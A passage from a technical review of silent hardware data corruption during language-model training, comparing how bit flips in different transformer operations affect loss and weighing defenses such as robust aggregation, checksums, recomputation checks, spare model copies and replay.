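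More frequent faults did more harm. After 1,000 steps, the 60-million-parameter model had a loss of 4.30 without faults. Faults in 0.1% of steps made no measurable difference, but the loss was 4.33 with faults in 1% of steps, 4.77 with faults in 10%, and 7.38 with faults in every step.

### Which operations do the damage

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the parts of a transformer, the network behind most language models. In a transformer's attention blocks, each word fragment has a query, a key and a value, and the match between queries and keys determines how much of each value the network uses. The researchers trained two models with about 130 million parameters each and, in 1% of the training steps, flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers.

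Faults in the values or in the feed-forward blocks caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but later correct updates mostly repaired the damage. Faults in the queries and keys barely affected the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end of the run. This is likely because attention weights stay between 0 and 1, so even a huge error in a query can't make them large. It can still direct attention to the wrong places, and the model then learns from a misleading gradient. The location of a fault mattered much less in the backward pass.

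This seems to contradict Altenbernd and colleagues' finding that forward faults do little lasting harm. But the faults in that study affected a small part of the GPU, whereas Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at once. Xia and colleagues could also detect changes in loss about a tenth as large as Altenbernd and colleagues could, because their fault-free runs ended with losses within 0.0005 of one another.

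Xia and colleagues protect the backward pass by multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ before computing gradients and dividing the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. While scaled, a gradient value of 0.000001 becomes 0.033. This changes one of its exponent bits from 0 to 1, so a flip in that bit shrinks the value instead of multiplying it by 65,536. The highest exponent bit is still 0 for any number below 2, which probably explains why this scaling alone failed when each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers.

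### Where the Byzantine model stops fitting

The Byzantine guarantees apply when a faulty machine computes a gradient by itself and sends it to a server, but they assume a much stronger adversary than a broken chip. A broken chip's errors aren't based on the other workers' gradients or aimed in the most harmful direction, and two broken chips are unlikely to make matching errors. With ten workers and protection against one faulty worker, no rule can have a robustness coefficient κ below 0.125, and the proven value for the trimmed mean is 0.84. The resulting error floor would apply to the whole run, even if the fault appeared only once a week.

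The assumption that the same workers stay Byzantine fits silent data corruption better. Lei and colleagues found that every fault they detected recurred on the same GPU, seconds to days later. One GPU passed all tests after a restart and failed again a month later. Operators should therefore remove a device after a confirmed error. Worker momentum is less suitable for such faults, because a single huge gradient stays in the worker's running average for many rounds.

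Some hardware errors are as hard to notice as a small-bias attack. In one GPU that Zheng and colleagues tested, matrix products were off by less than 0.001. Such an error would do lasting damage only if it kept pushing the model in a similar direction, and none of these studies establishes that it does.

A more basic problem is that no single GPU computes a large model's gradient. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold part of every layer. Suppose two of them compute a layer's output as the sum of two parts, 5 + 7. If the second GPU returns 700 instead of 7, both continue with 705. The error carries into every later layer and the backward pass, so both GPUs produce wrong gradients although only one is defective. A worker must therefore be at least a whole copy of the model, which may span hundreds of GPUs. This leaves few workers to compare, and excluding one removes many healthy GPUs.

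The copies usually have no server either. They combine their gradients by all-reduce, in which GPUs pass partial sums to one another until each has the total, so no GPU holds all the separate gradients that a median needs. The GPUs could instead divide the coordinates among themselves, so that each collects all n values for its own share, computes the median and sends the result to the rest. This moves about as much data as a standard all-reduce, but it can't use network hardware that adds numbers in transit. A defective GPU could also compute a wrong median for its share and send it to all the others, a failure that the theory excludes by assuming a server that never fails.

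### Comparing the defenses

The hardware studies compare alarms, checks and replays rather than aggregation rules, so the entry for robust aggregation is based only on theory. In the table, n is the number of copies of the model.

| Defense | Extra cost | What it catches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | An error floor in every round | Large errors in a minority of copies | Small errors, and faults shared by most copies |
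| Loss or gradient-norm alarm | Almost none | 16–17% of injected faults | Errors that cause no spike |
| Device screening | Hours offline | 20–30% of known defective GPUs | Faults that need particular inputs |
| Checksums and recomputation checks | 0.9–2.6% | All 8 faulty machines in one test | Operations without a check |
| One spare copy of the model | 1/n of the computation | Any mismatch in the copy it checks | All other copies in that step |
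| Duplicate execution | Up to 100% | Any error that differs between runs | Errors that repeat exactly |
| Gradient coding against one bad worker | 200% | Any error by one worker | Cost |

The figures for alarms and screening come from Zheng and colleagues. In their test with injected faults, the alarms that went off were more than 100 steps late on average. Screening results vary with the machines tested. In a study by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's diagnostics caught only two of eight faulty machines, but all eight had passed such tests before deployment. Other reports give a detection rate near 70%.

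Altenbernd and colleagues developed a better detection method, which repeats a training step when the size of the optimizer's update changes suddenly. In their tests, it added about 1% overhead and brought the final loss back to the fault-free level. However, they switched the faults off during the repeated step, whereas a defective GPU would still be defective. In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, the same method added 11–12% overhead and removed only part of the damage from small faults.

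### Checks inside the computation

A checksum tests a matrix product without repeating it. For C = AB, the sum of each row of C must equal the dot product of the same row of A with the vector of row sums of B. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the first row of C is (19, 22), which sums to 41. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and 1 · 11 + 2 · 15 is also 41. If a fault changed the 22 to 23, the row of C would sum to 42 and the two results would no longer match.

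A checksum test compares two results, which differ slightly in low-precision arithmetic even without a fault. Ma and colleagues could not detect errors reliably with checksums. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that those faults lay outside the matrix circuits, but Lei and colleagues attribute the problem to rounding. The GPU adds up products in 32-bit precision and then rounds the sum to 16 bits, which can hide the fault. By computing the checksum before this rounding, Lei and colleagues could detect errors about 10,000 times smaller.

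Lei and colleagues use a second check that needs little extra computation. Training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them in the backward pass. On a healthy GPU, both results are identical bit for bit, so the system can compare a short fingerprint of each. This check found 12 of their 18 incidents. It covers operations such as normalization, for which checksums don't work well, but it misses faults that produce the same wrong result twice. The two checks together slowed training by up to 2.6% in tests. Applying the checksums to only a sample of operations reduced the slowdown to 0.86% in production.

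The same system compares checksum errors across copies of the model and warns if one is far above the 90th percentile. This resembles robust aggregation, but it exchanges a few numbers instead of whole gradients, and it changes nothing when all copies are healthy. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from one suspect GPU whose fault the engineers could not reproduce.

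### Computing the same gradient more than once

Gradient coding assigns the same examples to several workers and uses the redundancy to correct errors. In the simplest form of DRACO, which *A Little Is Enough* overlooked, each group of 2b + 1 workers computes the same gradient and the server takes the majority result. Honest workers in a group agree exactly, so b Byzantine workers can't change the outcome, and there is no error floor. This takes 2b + 1 times the computation, or three times for a single Byzantine worker.

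Hardware faults don't justify that overhead. At one incident every eight days, even losing a full day of training each time would waste about 12% of the run, while gradient coding would add 200% more computation. Two results are enough to detect a fault, and the system can repeat the computation when they disagree. Xia and colleagues' SpareTrain duplicates every computation but reduces the overhead by using idle GPU time and results that the backward pass already recomputes.

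Ma and colleagues suggest a less compute-intensive version, in which one spare copy of the model repeats the work of a different copy in each step. With 20 copies, the spare adds 5% to the computation. If a faulty copy errs in one step out of 1,000, the spare would catch it after about 20,000 steps on average, so the method suits frequent faults better than rare ones.

Zheng and colleagues duplicate work only after a visible symptom appears. Their system restores an earlier state, splits the copies of the model into two halves and gives both the same data. Every operation is made repeatable, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. Healthy halves therefore produce identical results, and a mismatch points to the group with the faulty GPU. The replay takes fewer than 100 steps with under 4% overhead, and training resumes within an hour. The method found 40 defective GPUs, but their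 rarest fault appeared in about one replay in 100 million, too seldom for a short replay to reproduce reliably.
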